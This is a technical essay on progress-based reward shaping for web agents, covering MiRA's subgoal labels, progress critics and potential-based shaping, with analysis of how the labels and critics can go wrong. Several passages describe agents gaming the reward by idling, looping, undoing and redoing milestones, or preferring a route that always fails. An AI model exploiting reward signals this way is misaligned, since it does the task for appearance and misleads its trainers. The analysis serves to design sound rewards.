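Suppose the agent opens three irrelevant menus after creating the project, and the run takes 13 steps instead of 10. The last segment now runs from step 5 to step 13. Under interpolation, each of its eight steps adds 0.031, so the three useless clicks get as much credit as the three invitations. The staircase gives nothing to the useless clicks or the first two invitations, and gives the full 0.25 to the third invitation. With $t/T$, each of the thirteen steps adds 0.077. None of these labels separates useful steps from useless ones within a segment.

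Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering the runs they first train the critic on. They drop any run that repeats an identical action more than five times or has 15 or more steps. This removes the worst loops, though a 14-step run can still contain several pointless clicks.

Other methods deal with wasted steps more directly. ADMIRE, described in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, doesn't compute a progress curve, but in a successful run it gives milestone reward only to steps that hit a milestone. In a failed run, every step receives the share of milestones that the whole run achieved, plus a bonus if the step hit one. If the failed awesome-llms run hit three of four milestones, each of its ten steps would get at least 0.75, including any useless click.

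The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on another phone agent, has a judge score the whole run and then rate each action as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or off course (−1). Rating each action is the most direct way to tell an invitation from an irrelevant menu, but it requires many more judgements that could be wrong. The score for the whole run is the average of two fractions: the share of necessary subgoals that the agent reached, and the number of necessary subgoals divided by the number of steps. The second fraction is meant to discourage detours, but it also penalizes runs whose subgoals each take several steps. The successful awesome-llms run would get only 4/10 on this fraction, even though it contains no wasted action.

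A step can also undo earlier work. An agent might create the project under the wrong name, delete it and start again. If a subgoal stays complete once the judge has marked it, as the cumulative count in MiRA suggests, the label keeps rising while the agent deletes the project. Some progress labels in robotics can fall. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses recordings annotated with errors such as dropped objects to build labels that advance, decline during the error and then recover. *ARS* (2026) has an AI agent draw the progress curve from events it has verified in a video. The agent can interpolate between two events or change single points, so a brief setback can lower the curve without erasing earlier progress. A similar rule for websites would need a judge that rechecks subgoals it has already marked complete, which rules out skipping them, one of the easier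 ways to reduce judging.

### The same page can get different labels

An interpolated label depends on when the agent reaches the next subgoal, which can't be known from the current page. Suppose two agents take identical actions up to step 9, when all three members are in the project. One ends the attempt at step 10, so its label at step 9 is 0.95. The other scrolls around and ends at step 14, which makes its last segment nine steps long and lowers its label at step 9 to 0.86, even though both agents were in the same position at that step.

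The progress critic receives only the current page and the actions so far, so its best prediction for step 9 is between the two labels. As long as the judge's count is correct, two runs in the same state have completed the same number of subgoals, and their labels can differ by at most $1/K$, or 0.25 in MiRA. Labels based on $t/T$ have no such limit. The staircase label depends only on the subgoals completed so far, so identical histories always get identical labels.

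A model can also measure partial progress without looking ahead. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer "yes", "no" or "in progress" for each item on a checklist. Each item's score is the probability of "yes" plus half the probability of "in progress", and the step's score is the average over all items. If the model were certain that adding the members was in progress at step 7, the score would be 3.5/4, or 0.875, regardless of how long the agent took afterwards. The score would be the same at step 8, because a subgoal gets the same half credit from when it is started until it is finished.

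Hao and colleagues combine two signals. Their reward for a step is

$$\hat{r}_t = \lambda_r\, p_t + (1 - \lambda_r)\, k_t,$$

where $p_t$ is a weighted average of the entities' stains, $k_t$ is 1 at a verified key step and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance. The stains depend only on what has appeared on screen so far. But $p_t$ measures how much relevant material is visible, not how much the agent has just achieved. An agent that waits on a page showing the project and all three usernames would keep receiving it.

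Models trained on labels based on elapsed time may learn to follow time instead of progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models that score robot behaviour, using 1,117 videos of real robots. In some videos, the robot moved without achieving anything, or achieved something and then lost it. When elapsed time and the state of the task conflicted, most of the models followed elapsed time. Liang and colleagues note that time-based labels do not mark such cases separately. The models also differed in many other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

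There is a lack of evidence on which label trains the better agent. Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.009 for their stage-based model on new recordings, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, an earlier method that uses elapsed time, but they measured both against stage-based labels. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *ProgRM* compared agents trained on interpolated labels with agents trained on staircase labels, keeping everything else equal. Interpolation seems preferable when most steps between subgoals are useful, as in the awesome-llms run, and the staircase when agents wander a lot.

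### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the judge marks the second subgoal complete at step 3, when the agent has typed the name but not yet set the project to public. Interpolation now reaches 0.5 at step 3 and rises from there to 0.75 at step 5, so two labels change:

| Step | Interpolated, correct | Interpolated, early tick | Staircase, correct | Staircase, early tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
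| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The total error is 0.25 under both rules. In general, moving one tick by one step changes the sum of the labels by $1/K$ under either rule, except that moving the last tick has no effect in MiRA. The staircase puts the whole error on one step, while interpolation spreads it over the segments on either side of the tick. If those segments were each ten steps long, nearly twenty labels would be slightly wrong.

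The spread matters because the agent's reward comes from changes in the score. With correct labels, creating the project at step 5 adds 0.25. After the early tick, it adds only 0.125, even though the judge assessed that step correctly. Under the staircase, step 5 still adds 0.25, but typing the name gets all the credit for the second subgoal and setting the visibility gets none. A critic that learns from many runs will partly average out such mistakes if they occur at random, but not if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

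Anchoring protects against a late or early last *tick*, but not against every mistake about the last subgoal. Suppose the judge wrongly marks the fourth subgoal complete at step 3, perhaps because the page lists the agent's usual collaborators. The count doesn't record which subgoals are complete, so the key steps become 2, 3, 4 and 5. The label reaches 0.75 at step 4, and the last segment runs from there to step 10. Creating the project then adds only 0.04 instead of 0.25, and every label from step 3 to step 9 is too high, by as much as 0.25.

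Liang and colleagues likewise point out that, for robots, errors in marking where a stage begins and ends carry over to the labels within it. They recommend measuring the accuracy of the boundaries and the labels separately. For a judge of subgoals, this would mean checking both whether it identifies the right step and whether its final answer is correct.

### Successful runs with missing ticks

The formula needs a step $t_j$ for every subgoal. MiRA's published training procedure identifies $t_1$ to $t_K$ in each successful run, which assumes that all of them exist. But in about 40% of the successful runs in Wang and colleagues' validation, at least one subgoal was never ticked, and the paper doesn't explain how to label such runs. The agent in that test had already been trained with MiRA, so the share may have been different among the runs used to train the critic, but it was unlikely to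 be negligible.

These runs cause no difficulty if the only missing tick is the last one expected, because anchoring already supplies it and the labels are the same as if the judge had marked it. This may be the case for many tasks that ask for information, such as the total of an invoice. Anchoring doesn't help when an earlier tick is missing. Suppose the judge overlooks the visibility setting in the awesome-llms run, so it never marks the second subgoal but marks the others at steps 2, 5 and 9.

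The simplest option is to discard the run. Chen and colleagues do this with recordings that lack any of the prescribed stages. This keeps the labels clean, but at MiRA's rate it could remove up to 40% of the successful runs. Runs that took a valid shortcut would be among the first discarded, so the critic would learn mainly from the standard route and might score other routes too low.

A developer could keep the run in at least three ways. The first is to leave $K$ at 4 and count the end of the run as the missing tick. The label would then be 0.5 at step 5 and 0.75 at step 9, and would jump to 1 at the end. The second is to divide by 3, the number of subgoals the judge marked. The third is to infer the missing tick from a later one. Because the agent has created the project, it must have got past the form, so step 5 can have its usual label of 0.75.

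| Treatment of the run | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four ticks present, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| End of the run replaces the missing tick | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Divide by the three marked subgoals | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Infer the missing tick from the next one | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

Letting the end replace the missing tick is the worst option, because it assigns a quarter of all progress to the command that ends the attempt. With two missing ticks, it would assign half. Dividing by the number of marked subgoals avoids this and never fails outright, since with only one tick it reduces to $t/T$. But it gives the same page a different label depending on what the judge missed elsewhere in the run. Inference from later ticks stays closest to the complete labels and seems the best choice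 when the subgoals have a natural order, as they do here. It is less suitable for tasks such as liking several posts, where completing a later item is no evidence that an earlier one was completed.

*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) takes the opposite approach for reasoning tasks. It trains models on problems with several parts and gives credit only for the parts before the first wrong answer. Answers marked (1, 1, 0, 1) become (1, 1, 0, 0) and score 0.5, whereas MiRA's count gives 0.75 and ProgRM's labelling by position gives 1. The strict rule is reasonable when the outcome is unknown or the run failed. In a run that succeeded, a 0 before a 1 more likely means that the judge missed the subgoal's completion or that the agent didn't need the subgoal, so removing the later 1 would discard correct information.

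The formula also fails when the judge marks two subgoals complete at the same step. For example, the judge might be unable to confirm that the project is public until the project's page appears, and so mark both the second and third subgoals at step 5. Then $t_2 = t_3$, and the fraction for the segment between them is zero divided by zero. The natural solution is to give step 5 the higher value, 0.75. The labels for steps 3 and 4 then fall to 0.33 and 0.42, and creating the project adds 0.33 rather than 0.25, because some of the credit for filling in the form moves to that step.

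## Training a model to predict the progress score

MiRA labels only successful runs, but training requires a score at every step of every run. MiRA's initial Gemma agent solves about 31% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, so on tasks of that difficulty more than two-thirds of its runs would have no labels. The progress critic learns from the labelled steps to predict how far along a successful run usually is, given the page and the earlier actions. It can then score steps that the judge has never checked.

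The critic is also much faster than a prompted judge, and its scores are smoother. A small change in the page can flip a judge's answer from no to yes, whereas the critic's score can rise by a few hundredths. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests combining the two, with a small model for frequent updates and a large one for important transitions and uncertain states.

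An agent can also score its own progress, without a separate critic. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RePro, in which the agent estimates its progress while acting, then scores every step again once it knows the outcome. Increases in the hindsight scores become part of the reward. A pilot study on a simulated shop suggests that hindsight helps. Asking for a progress estimate before each action lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. Adding example runs that the same model had scored in hindsight raised the rates to 59.6% and 47.3%. In one case, the model without examples treated a colour as already selected and estimated its progress at 80%, while the model with examples treated the colour as available but not yet selected and estimated 45%.

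These estimates were used to choose actions rather than to compute rewards, so the evidence is indirect. A progress critic scores each step before the run's outcome is known, but it is trained on labels computed after runs have ended.

### The critic and its input

Wang and colleagues turn Gemma into a critic that outputs a number instead of text. A small neural network, the output head, takes the model's internal representation of the input and returns a single number $z$. A sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, converts $z$ to a value between 0 and 1.

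The critic's input contains the task instruction, the actions so far and the current page. After step 5 of the awesome-llms run, for example, it would contain the request for a public project with three members, the five actions and the new project's page. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the input does not include the four subgoals, so the critic has to infer the stages of a task from the instruction and from similar tasks in its training data.

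To collect that data, they had two agents attempt 1,237 tasks. One was a Llama model trained with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method for web agents, and the other was a Gemma agent trained by reinforcement learning without subgoals. They then trained the critic for three epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate for the agent and the value critic. They explain that predicting a finely graded score requires stronger updates than ordinary value estimation.

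This first round is only a warm-up. During reinforcement learning, the trainer keeps updating the critic on new runs, so the critic's scores can adapt to pages that the original agents never reached. The same page may therefore get a different score later in training.

### The critic learns the average label

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the label. Suppose many labelled steps look the same to the critic, so that it has to give them all one score $q$. The average loss is then

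$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - p^*)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(q - \mathbb{E}[p^* \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the input and $p^*$ the label. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q$ equals the average label. The second term is the spread of the labels, which the critic can't reduce.

*ProgRM* uses the same form of input but a different loss, binary cross-entropy:

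$$-p^* \log q - (1 - p^*) \log(1 - q).$$

The average label minimises this loss too, so with enough data the two critics would give the same scores. They differ in how quickly they correct extreme mistakes. If the label is 0.75 and the prediction is 0.02, the gradient with respect to $z$ is about 25 times as large under cross-entropy as under squared error, because the sigmoid is nearly flat near 0. At a prediction of 0.5, the factor is 2. The choice of loss probably matters less than the labels.

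Averaging over similar runs removes some of the judge's mistakes. At step 3 of the successful awesome-llms run, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.5 if the judge ticks the second subgoal one step early, and falls to 0.33 if it ticks it one step late. If each mistake occurs in a tenth of similar runs, the average label is 0.383, close to the correct 0.375. If the judge is early in a fifth of the runs and never late, the average rises to 0.4, and if it is always early, the critic learns 0.5.

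The judge's mistakes cancel only if they are equally likely to be too high or too low and the critic can't predict them from its input. A judge that counts three typed names as three added members makes a predictable mistake, because the names are visible on the page. The critic will learn to give those pages a high score, and its training loss will be low because it reproduces the judge's labels, including the wrong ones. Averaging also needs many similar steps. When a task has only one or two successful runs, a model of this size may memorise their labels.

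Wang and colleagues argue that a badly chosen subgoal has limited influence, because if it doesn't correlate with success, the critic's error stays high and the extra reward shrinks. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete. The error depends on how hard the labels are to predict, not on whether the subgoal correlates with success. Suppose one subgoal is to open the user's profile page, and every successful agent happened to do so at the start. The labels would be easy to predict, and the critic would give the full reward for opening the page. Since the data contain only successes, we couldn't tell from them whether opening the page had made success more likely.

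*ProgRM*'s errors at key steps give an idea of how far mistakes in the labels carry over to the critic. The table covers the models trained on milestones and on recipes, a model trained only on success and failure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was prompted but not trained for the task.

| Source of the score | Average error at key steps |
|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark's milestones | 0.036 |
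| Trained on automatic labels from recipes | 0.126 |
| Trained on success or failure only | 0.171 |
| Claude, reasoning before it answers | 0.177 |
| Claude, answering directly | 0.638 |

The first two models differ only in their labels, so the labels account for the 0.09 gap between them. The recipes improved on plain outcomes by only half as much (0.045). When the models were used to judge whether whole runs had succeeded, the one with automatic labels wrongly accepted a failed run in 7.3% of all cases, compared with 1.3% for the one trained on milestones. The last row is weak evidence about Claude as a judge, because without reasoning Claude gave final steps an average score of 0.000 and was probably not producing usable estimates.

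### What successful runs leave out

Wang and colleagues exclude failed runs and long or repetitive successful ones from the training data, so that high scores go to the direct route that successful agents share. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but the critic then has to score failing runs, which are unlike those it was trained on.

A critic trained only on successful runs estimates how far along a run would be *if it were going to succeed*. Its training data don't constrain its score for a page that never occurs in a successful run. Suppose the agent mistakenly creates a public project called "awesome-lms". No labelled run contains this mistake, and the page looks almost exactly like one labelled 0.75, so the critic will probably score it near 0.75. The value critic also learns from failures, so it could learn that such a run is unlikely to succeed.

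Loops are a more serious problem because the filters remove the runs in which agents got stuck. The critic also never receives a history of 15 or more actions during its warm-up. If an agent is still clicking the same button at step 25, the critic extrapolates the score from shorter runs that mostly went well.

Wang and colleagues describe the data inconsistently. In the main text, they say that the exploratory runs ranged from early failures to complete successes, and that they used the subgoal checker to label every step before training. But they say in a footnote that they sample only successful runs, and in the appendix that the critic learns only from those. Most likely, the two agents produced both kinds of run and the researchers then discarded the failures.

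The paper is less clear about what happens after the warm-up. In the published algorithm, the critic's later updates train on all new runs, including failed ones, plus selected earlier successes, and no step removes the failures first. If the failed runs stay in, the critic eventually learns from them, but the paper doesn't explain how to label them. If they are left out, the critic adapts to the agent's new successes but still has no examples of failed runs.

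*ProgRM* labels failed runs from the start. Its data contain 5,729 successful and 4,709 failed runs. Because the failed runs tend to be longer, it uses only about 63% of their steps, which keeps the number of steps from each kind roughly equal. Some failures are artificial, made by taking random actions or by pairing a run with the instruction for a different task. The mismatched pairs show the critic that a sensible-looking series of actions can make no progress on the task it was given. MiRA's successful runs contain no such pairs, because every page in them appears with an instruction that the agent went on to fulfil.

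Two published examples suggest that this worked. In a failed run, the predicted score rose at the useful actions and stopped short of 1. In a successful run, the score fell when the agent went back a page after searching, then recovered. The labels never fall within a run, so the critic must have learned the drop from similar pages in different runs. These are only two examples, chosen to illustrate the method. Failed runs also add labelling errors, because a recipe can match an action that achieved nothing.

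### A critic could learn to count

In a successful run, the label rises with almost every step, and the input lists all the actions so far. A critic could therefore predict progress quite well by counting the actions and ignoring the page. For the successful awesome-llms run, the label $t/T$ differs from MiRA's interpolated label by only 0.1 on average. The length of the run isn't available in advance, but the critic could estimate it from the instruction, because adding three members usually takes more steps than finding an invoice. Wang and colleagues' example of the agent's input numbers each round, so if the critic's input has the same format, the critic could read the number instead of counting.

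It is unknown whether MiRA's critic does this. A good critic would also use the legitimate evidence in the action list, such as the click that created the project. But training does little to make the critic rely on that evidence rather than the count, because the two nearly always agree in short, direct runs.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found this problem in robot demonstrations of two tasks with repeated movements. Elapsed time alone correctly predicted how many repetitions the robot had completed at 89% of steps on one task and 80% on the other, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number. The demonstrations contained almost no idle stretches, so training on them didn't penalise a model for inferring progress from time. MiRA's filter against long repetition has a similar effect, because it removes most of the runs in which steps accumulate without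 progress.

A model can take this shortcut even without special training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the progress shown in each frame of a robot video. When the frames were in order, the estimates tended to rise steadily regardless of how well the robot did. They suspect this comes from training on videos in their natural order. Their method, GVL, shuffles every frame except the first, so the model has to judge each frame by its content.

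In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to predict $t/T$ from video, normally with position information for only the first frame. When they gave every frame its position, the scores followed the order of frames in new successful demonstrations more closely, and the rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the critic became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by a robot in training, and that correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They think the critic had learned to predict rising progress regardless of the input.

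Labels based on subgoals do not seem to avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues label T-shirt folding by stage and also train their critic on "rewound" videos, a technique from ReWiND that plays part of a demonstration backwards and labels it with falling progress. When trained without rewound videos, the critic had a slightly lower error on new demonstrations (0.008 instead of 0.009), but it correctly classified only 30 of 36 real robot runs as successful, partly successful or failed, compared with 35 when trained with them. It no longer recognised three of the twelve complete failures.

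This second result doesn't prove that the critic was counting, since position information was still restricted to the first frame. The critic may just have seen too few examples of things going wrong. Either way, a low error on successful runs is weak evidence that MiRA's critic will score failing runs accurately.

Hiding the history would prevent counting, but the model could then confuse similar-looking states from different points in the task. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five progress models for robots without giving them information about how far along the task was. When a robot pressed a button eight times, the frames looked nearly identical, and the models gave them nearly identical scores. On a website, an empty invitation box may look the same before the first invitation and after the second. *TimeRewarder* (2025) predicts the time between two video frames from the frames themselves,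 which lets the model compare two states without a count. For a web agent, however, two pages alone may not show whether the agent made the project public.

### Testing the critic on stalled runs

A developer can test for counting by scoring runs in which the agent keeps acting but achieves nothing:

1. Cut a successful run after a step whose progress is known. For awesome-llms, this could be step 5, where the project exists and the label is 0.75.
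2. Add ten actions that leave the site unchanged, such as scrolling down and up again or opening and closing a menu.
3. Score every step and see whether predicted progress still climbs.
4. Repeat this for many tasks, and compare the average rise per idle step with the rise per useful step.

A critic that bases its score on the page should stay near 0.75, while one that tracks the number of steps will keep rising towards 1. MiRA's interpolated labels give credit to any step between two subgoals, so even a critic that reproduces them perfectly may reward the first scroll or two. A small rise at first therefore doesn't necessarily show that the critic is counting steps, but a steady climb over ten idle steps would be much harder to explain by the labels.

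Loops from real runs make a more realistic test than artificial ones. Wang and colleagues' failure analyser already marks the step at which an agent enters a loop, so a developer could score the run from that step. A simple model that predicts the label from the step number alone would also be a useful baseline. If the critic is barely more accurate than this baseline on new successful runs, it has either learned to count steps or learned little that the step number doesn't already provide.

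The published evidence on MiRA doesn't settle whether its critic measures progress or only counts steps. Wang and colleagues plot the critic's score rising throughout a successful GitLab run, but a critic that only counted steps would produce a similar curve. Their trained agents got stuck less often than before, which is weak evidence against pure counting, since rewarding every step should do little to discourage loops. *ProgRM* reports the error at key steps, which can't detect counting either because it leaves out the steps between them, where a stalled agent spends its time. Its example of a score that fell after the agent went back is better evidence against counting, but it comes from a single run.

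If a critic fails the test, the simplest remedy is to add idle steps to its training data. *ProgRM* does something similar, creating extra successful runs by inserting actions with no net effect, such as scrolling down and back up. With MiRA's labels, the developer would have to hold the score constant during the inserted steps, because recomputing the interpolation would spread the segment's progress over them and train the critic to score idling as progress.

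Rewinding is harder to apply to websites than to robot videos. Played backwards, a video of a robot grasping a cup looks like a robot letting go, so a lower score is correct. But returning to GitLab's new-project page doesn't delete the project the agent just created. A critic trained on rewound web pages could therefore learn to penalise harmless navigation. Real failed runs, labelled by what the agent had achieved at each step, are probably a better source of examples.

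## Adding progress to the reward

The critic can score every step of every run, but the trainer still has to turn those scores into rewards. There are several simple ways to do this that look alike but encourage different behaviour.

### Paying for the score, the milestone or the increase

Suppose the agent has typed "awesome-llms" into GitLab's form. It then sets the visibility to public, back to private, and to public again. A correct progress score would go from 0.25 to 0.5, back to 0.25, and to 0.5 again. The table shows what each click would earn under four rules, all with MiRA's shaping weight of 0.3.

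| What the trainer pays for | Public | Private | Public again | Total | Each further pair of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current score | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Every milestone hit | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| The first hit of each milestone | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| The change in score | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |

Rewarding the score itself is the most dangerous rule, because an agent can earn reward by waiting. Once it has created the project, it earns 0.225 for every further step, so five rounds of scrolling earn more than the outcome reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of reward shaping for locomotion, contrasts this rule with one that rewards only improvement in the score.

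An agent rewarded every time it reaches a milestone can collect the same reward repeatedly by undoing and redoing its work. The bicycle agent from 1998 rode in loops for a similar reason, because it was not penalized for moving away from the goal. A trainer can instead record which milestones the agent has reached and reward each one only once, which ADMIRE's pointer to the next milestone makes possible. When Hao and colleagues trained agents with ADMIRE and OS-Themis for comparison, they gave a reward of 1 to each step that reached a milestone and 0 to every other step. But an agent rewarded only the first time it reaches a milestone keeps the reward even if it later undoes the milestone.

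Rewarding changes in the score solves both problems without keeping a record. If a cycle of actions returns the score to where it started, the rises and falls add up to zero. The critic may not lower its score when the agent undoes something, because MiRA's labels never fall within a run. But if the score stays at 0.5 after the switch to private, the next switch to public can't raise it again, so repeating the clicks still adds no reward.

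This protection is incomplete because MiRA's critic also receives the list of past actions, which grows with every click. The agent therefore never returns to exactly the same state, and the critic's score may rise during a loop if it depends on the number of steps. But the score can't exceed 1, so an agent at 0.75 can gain at most 0.075 in extra reward by looping, however long it continues.

### The form that leaves the best policy unchanged

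Ng and colleagues proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any score of a state, which they call its potential. The trainer replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added reward is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by one step. Ng and colleagues gave methods for constructing potentials from subgoals when they introduced the theorem.

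The proof is short. Suppose a run starts in $s_1$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$, the state after its last action. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1),$$

because every potential in between occurs twice with opposite signs. For example, step 1 contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_2)$ and step 2 contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_2)$. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends remain, and $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for all runs that start from the same page, whatever the agent does. If $\Phi(s_{T+1})$ is zero, the extra reward shifts the return of every run by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The same argument works from any later state, so the best action in each state doesn't change either.

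The condition on the last state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end in one of two states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1{,}000\gamma$, so it prefers the second state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

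The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if it stops only because it reached a step limit. The same page can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue. As Grześ explains, the final step then cancels the potential the agent has built up. In the failed awesome-llms run, the agent would lose all its progress reward when the attempt ended.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward not of this form may make an inferior policy look best. A reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potential, even if the critic only counts steps, though such a critic might slow down learning.

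*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains that the extra reward helps by giving the agent a head start, even though the best policy stays the same. The proof compares two learners that keep a table of Q-values, their estimates of the return from each action in each state. One receives the extra reward, while the other starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both make the same updates and, under the usual rules for choosing actions, have the same probability of taking any given action next. Wiewiora warns that poor starting values can greatly lengthen the search for a goal. LLM agents don't learn from a table, so the comparison is only a rough guide for them.

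The critic's continued training may also be a complication because, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, earlier proofs assumed a potential that stays fixed during learning. But the terms still cancel if each state's score has the same value both times it occurs in the sum. MiRA's published algorithm appears to meet this condition, because it updates the critic before scoring whole runs with it.

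If every run on a task receives the same total extra reward, as the theorem requires, a trainer that compares only the totals of whole runs, such as GRPO, learns nothing from that reward. Eight failed runs would still tie, even if one had created the project and another had never left the first page. Developers often want subgoal rewards to break such ties, but the theorem rules out lasting credit for a failed run. The exact form can only help a trainer that evaluates steps separately.

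### What MiRA changes

Wang and colleagues use a slightly different reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big],$$

where $P$ is the progress critic's score and $\alpha$ the shaping weight. Their discount factor is 0.9, but the formula leaves it out. It also doesn't set the score at the end of a run to zero. The first difference becomes clearer if we split the extra reward into two parts:

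$$\alpha\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big] = \underbrace{\gamma\alpha P(s_{t+1}) - \alpha P(s_t)}_{\text{invariant form}} + \underbrace{\alpha(1-\gamma)P(s_{t+1})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first part is Ng and colleagues' form with the potential $\Phi = \alpha P$. The remainder is a small reward at every step for being in a state with a high score. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this reward is 0.0225 at a score of 0.75.

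Even so, MiRA gives a waiting agent no extra reward if its score stays at 0.75. The invariant form would subtract 0.0225 for that step, and the remainder cancels this penalty. The remainder also leaves a tiny net gain in some cycles. Switching the project to public adds 0.075, and switching it back one step later subtracts 0.075 × 0.9 = 0.0675, discounted to the time of the first click. The agent would do better to leave the project public, so this gain is unlikely to matter much.

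The missing zero at the end is more serious. Without discounting, the extra rewards of a run add up to

$$\alpha\big[P(\text{end}) - P(\text{start})\big].$$

If the score starts at 0, a successful run earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 in total, and a run that fails after completing three of the four subgoals earns 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225.

Suppose the agent has two ways to attempt the awesome-llms task. The first always completes the first three subgoals and then fails to add the members. The second copies an existing project that already has the right members, which works 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. With the outcome reward alone, copying is better, because it earns 0.15 on average and the first approach earns 0. With MiRA's reward, copying earns 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.195 on average, which is less than the first approach earns, so the agent should prefer the approach that always fails. Copying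 is better only if it succeeds more than 17% of the time.

The size of this bias depends on how many subgoals the riskier route completes when it fails. If failed copies completed two subgoals on average, the break-even chance would fall from 17% to about 6.5%. On most tasks, the actions that lead to success also complete subgoals, so the two rewards will usually favour the same route.

Discounting makes the bias larger, because progress comes earlier than success. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three subgoals completed at steps 2, 4 and 5 are worth 0.17 from step 1. A successful ten-step run is worth 0.59, of which 0.39 comes from the outcome. If copying also took ten steps and earned its progress at the same steps, it would need a 29% chance of success to be preferable. If success came only at step 30, the outcome would be worth less than 0.05 at step 1. The progress reward can therefore most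 easily outweigh the outcome on long tasks, where developers most want extra reward.

The subgoal reward that Wang and colleagues use isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, although they say that the progress critic "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion." When they introduce the theory, they say that exact shaping is rarely practical and that their method, like many others, gives up the guarantee in exchange for a signal the agent can learn from. Their appendix proves that the optimal policy is unchanged, but the proof is a version of Wiewiora's result for the discounted form, which isn't the reward they use. They also suggest gradually withdrawing the subgoal reward in future work so that the final policy doesn't over-optimise it, which would be unnecessary if the reward couldn't affect that policy.

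There may be a practical reason to leave out the discount, though the MiRA paper doesn't give one. Inviting primer raises MiRA's interpolated label from 0.8 to 0.85. In the exact form, with a discount factor of 0.9, this correct action would earn 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.85 − 0.8), or about −0.01. A discount factor of 0.99 would make the reward positive. Setting the final score to zero is even easier, but it would remove the lasting credit for failed runs.

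### From reward to advantage

The effect of the progress reward on training depends on how the trainer estimates the advantage of each action. Wang and colleagues take a weighted average of two estimates:

$$A_t = \lambda\big[r'_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + (1-\lambda)\big[G_t - V(s_t)\big].$$

Here $V$ is the value critic, trained only on whether runs succeeded, and $G_t$ is the discounted sum of shaped rewards from step $t$ to the end. The one-step estimate uses the critic's estimate of the next state's value. The full-run estimate uses the rewards that followed, so it doesn't depend on the critic's predictions for later states, but it varies a lot from run to run. Training then moves the log-probability of each action, relative to a reference version of the agent, towards a target proportional to that action's advantage.

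For example, the agent creates the project at step 5 of the awesome-llms task. Suppose the value critic estimates the chance of success at 0.6 before this action and 0.7 after it, and the progress score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the successful run, the progress score then stays at 0.75 until the agent adds the last member at step 9. The table shows the advantage of creating the project in both runs.

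| Run | Reward | One-step estimate | Full-run estimate | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Outcome only | 0.03 | −0.60 | −0.29 |
| Failed | Outcome and progress | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| Successful | Outcome only | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Successful | Outcome and progress | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With an equal mix, creating the project still has a negative advantage in the failed run, though the progress reward makes it about a quarter smaller. Making it positive would take a $\lambda$ above 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the outcome reward alone. Wang and colleagues don't list $\lambda$ among their training settings, so it is unclear how MiRA treats such an action. In the successful run, the progress reward makes a clear difference, because the action would have almost no advantage without it.

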